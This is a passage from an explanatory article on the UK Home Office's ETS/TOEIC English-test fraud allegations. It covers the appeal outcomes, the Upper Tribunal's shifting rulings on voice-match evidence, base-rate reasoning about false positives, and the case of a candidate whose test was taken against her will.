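Many people could appeal only from abroad, until the courts ruled in December 2017 that this did not protect their rights sufficiently. By March 2019 tribunals had heard about 12,500 first-level appeals involving people with invalid or questionable results. The appellants had won 3,714 and the Home Office 5,563. These figures do not show what share were innocent, because people usually had to appeal on human rights grounds and could win for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as having a British child. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. In 17% the appellant had proved their innocence, and in 57% the Home Office had failed to prove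 cheating.

Skipping the hearing also saved little money. The Home Office estimated that it had spent £21 million on the affair by November 2017, including £5.5 million on appeals and judicial reviews.

### Two tribunals on the same evidence

In March 2016 Britain's Upper Tribunal allowed two students' appeals "without hesitation", according to *Lead ETS/TOEIC deception appeals allowed in the Upper Tribunal*. The ruling, *SM and Qadir*, held that the government's evidence was enough to require the students to answer it. But that evidence had "multiple frailties", and once the students had given their own evidence, the government could not prove that they had been dishonest.

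Six years later, after hearing new witnesses, the Upper Tribunal took a very different view from its earlier one. In *DK and RK* (2022), it called the evidence "amply sufficient" to require a response from anyone whose test ETS attributed to a stand-in. It held that the burden of proving fraud stays with the government throughout, and that the standard is the balance of probabilities, however serious the consequences.

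Much of the judges' reasoning resembles the base-rate calculation for flags. Courts had convicted people who ran test centres, and the judges found it beyond doubt that some centres existed to produce fraudulent certificates. An accusation against one candidate was therefore far more plausible than in an honest examination. The judges added that general evidence of fraud can never prove that a particular candidate cheated unless the fraud was universal.

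This reasoning works best when the evidence of widespread fraud is independent of the voice matches. At one centre, investigators found a spreadsheet that listed a second name, probably a stand-in's, beside 145 of 795 tests. That suggests that at least 18% of the tests there were fraudulent. At that rate, roughly 95% of the flags from a check as accurate as the one in the earlier worked example would be correct.

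The expert whose estimate the tribunal relied on put false positives at about 1%, and another thought they might be 3%. At those rates, about 340 or 1,000 of the UK results classed as invalid would be wrong. Either rate is compatible with a finding that the evidence was generally reliable, but with that many possible errors, everyone whose result was classed as invalid needed a real opportunity to answer.

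A cross-party parliamentary group had called the evidence "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe" in 2019, according to EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* (2022). The tribunal refused to admit the group's report because doing so would have breached parliamentary privilege, but it did consider what three experts had told the group.

Later decisions have followed the 2022 ruling. New Law Journal's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Akter and others* (2022) reports that the Court of Appeal considered it that year in a case the Home Office won. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government told Parliament that it saw no need for a major change of approach. In the Upper Tribunal's *IA/02764/2021*, the judges set aside a decision in an appellant's favour, partly because the first judge had not addressed *DK and RK*. The remaining question was whether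 the appellant could give "a sufficiently cogent response" to the evidence of deception. The burden of proof has not formally moved, but it may seem to an appellant without the original recording that it has.

### What the listeners could not decide

The ETS listeners had no way to detect a recording filed under the wrong name. The tribunal accepted other evidence that the system generated a unique number when a candidate logged in, and that nobody had identified a wrong entry. In 2016, however, experts for both sides had said they could not be completely confident, because the audio files lacked their original time, date and location stamps. An examination authority can avoid this dispute by preserving the original files, with those stamps, from the day of the test.

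The listeners also could not judge what a candidate had intended. Bernita Basnet, from Nepal, went to a London test centre in May 2013 after paying her solicitor a substantial fee. She spoke good English and did not need help. According to the judge who sentenced the centre's staff, a woman sat down next to her and insisted on taking the test for her despite her protests. If ETS had matched that woman's voice to another candidate's test, the software and both listeners would have been right, and it would have been right to cancel the certificate, because Basnet had not taken the test. But somebody would have had to ask her to learn that she had objected.
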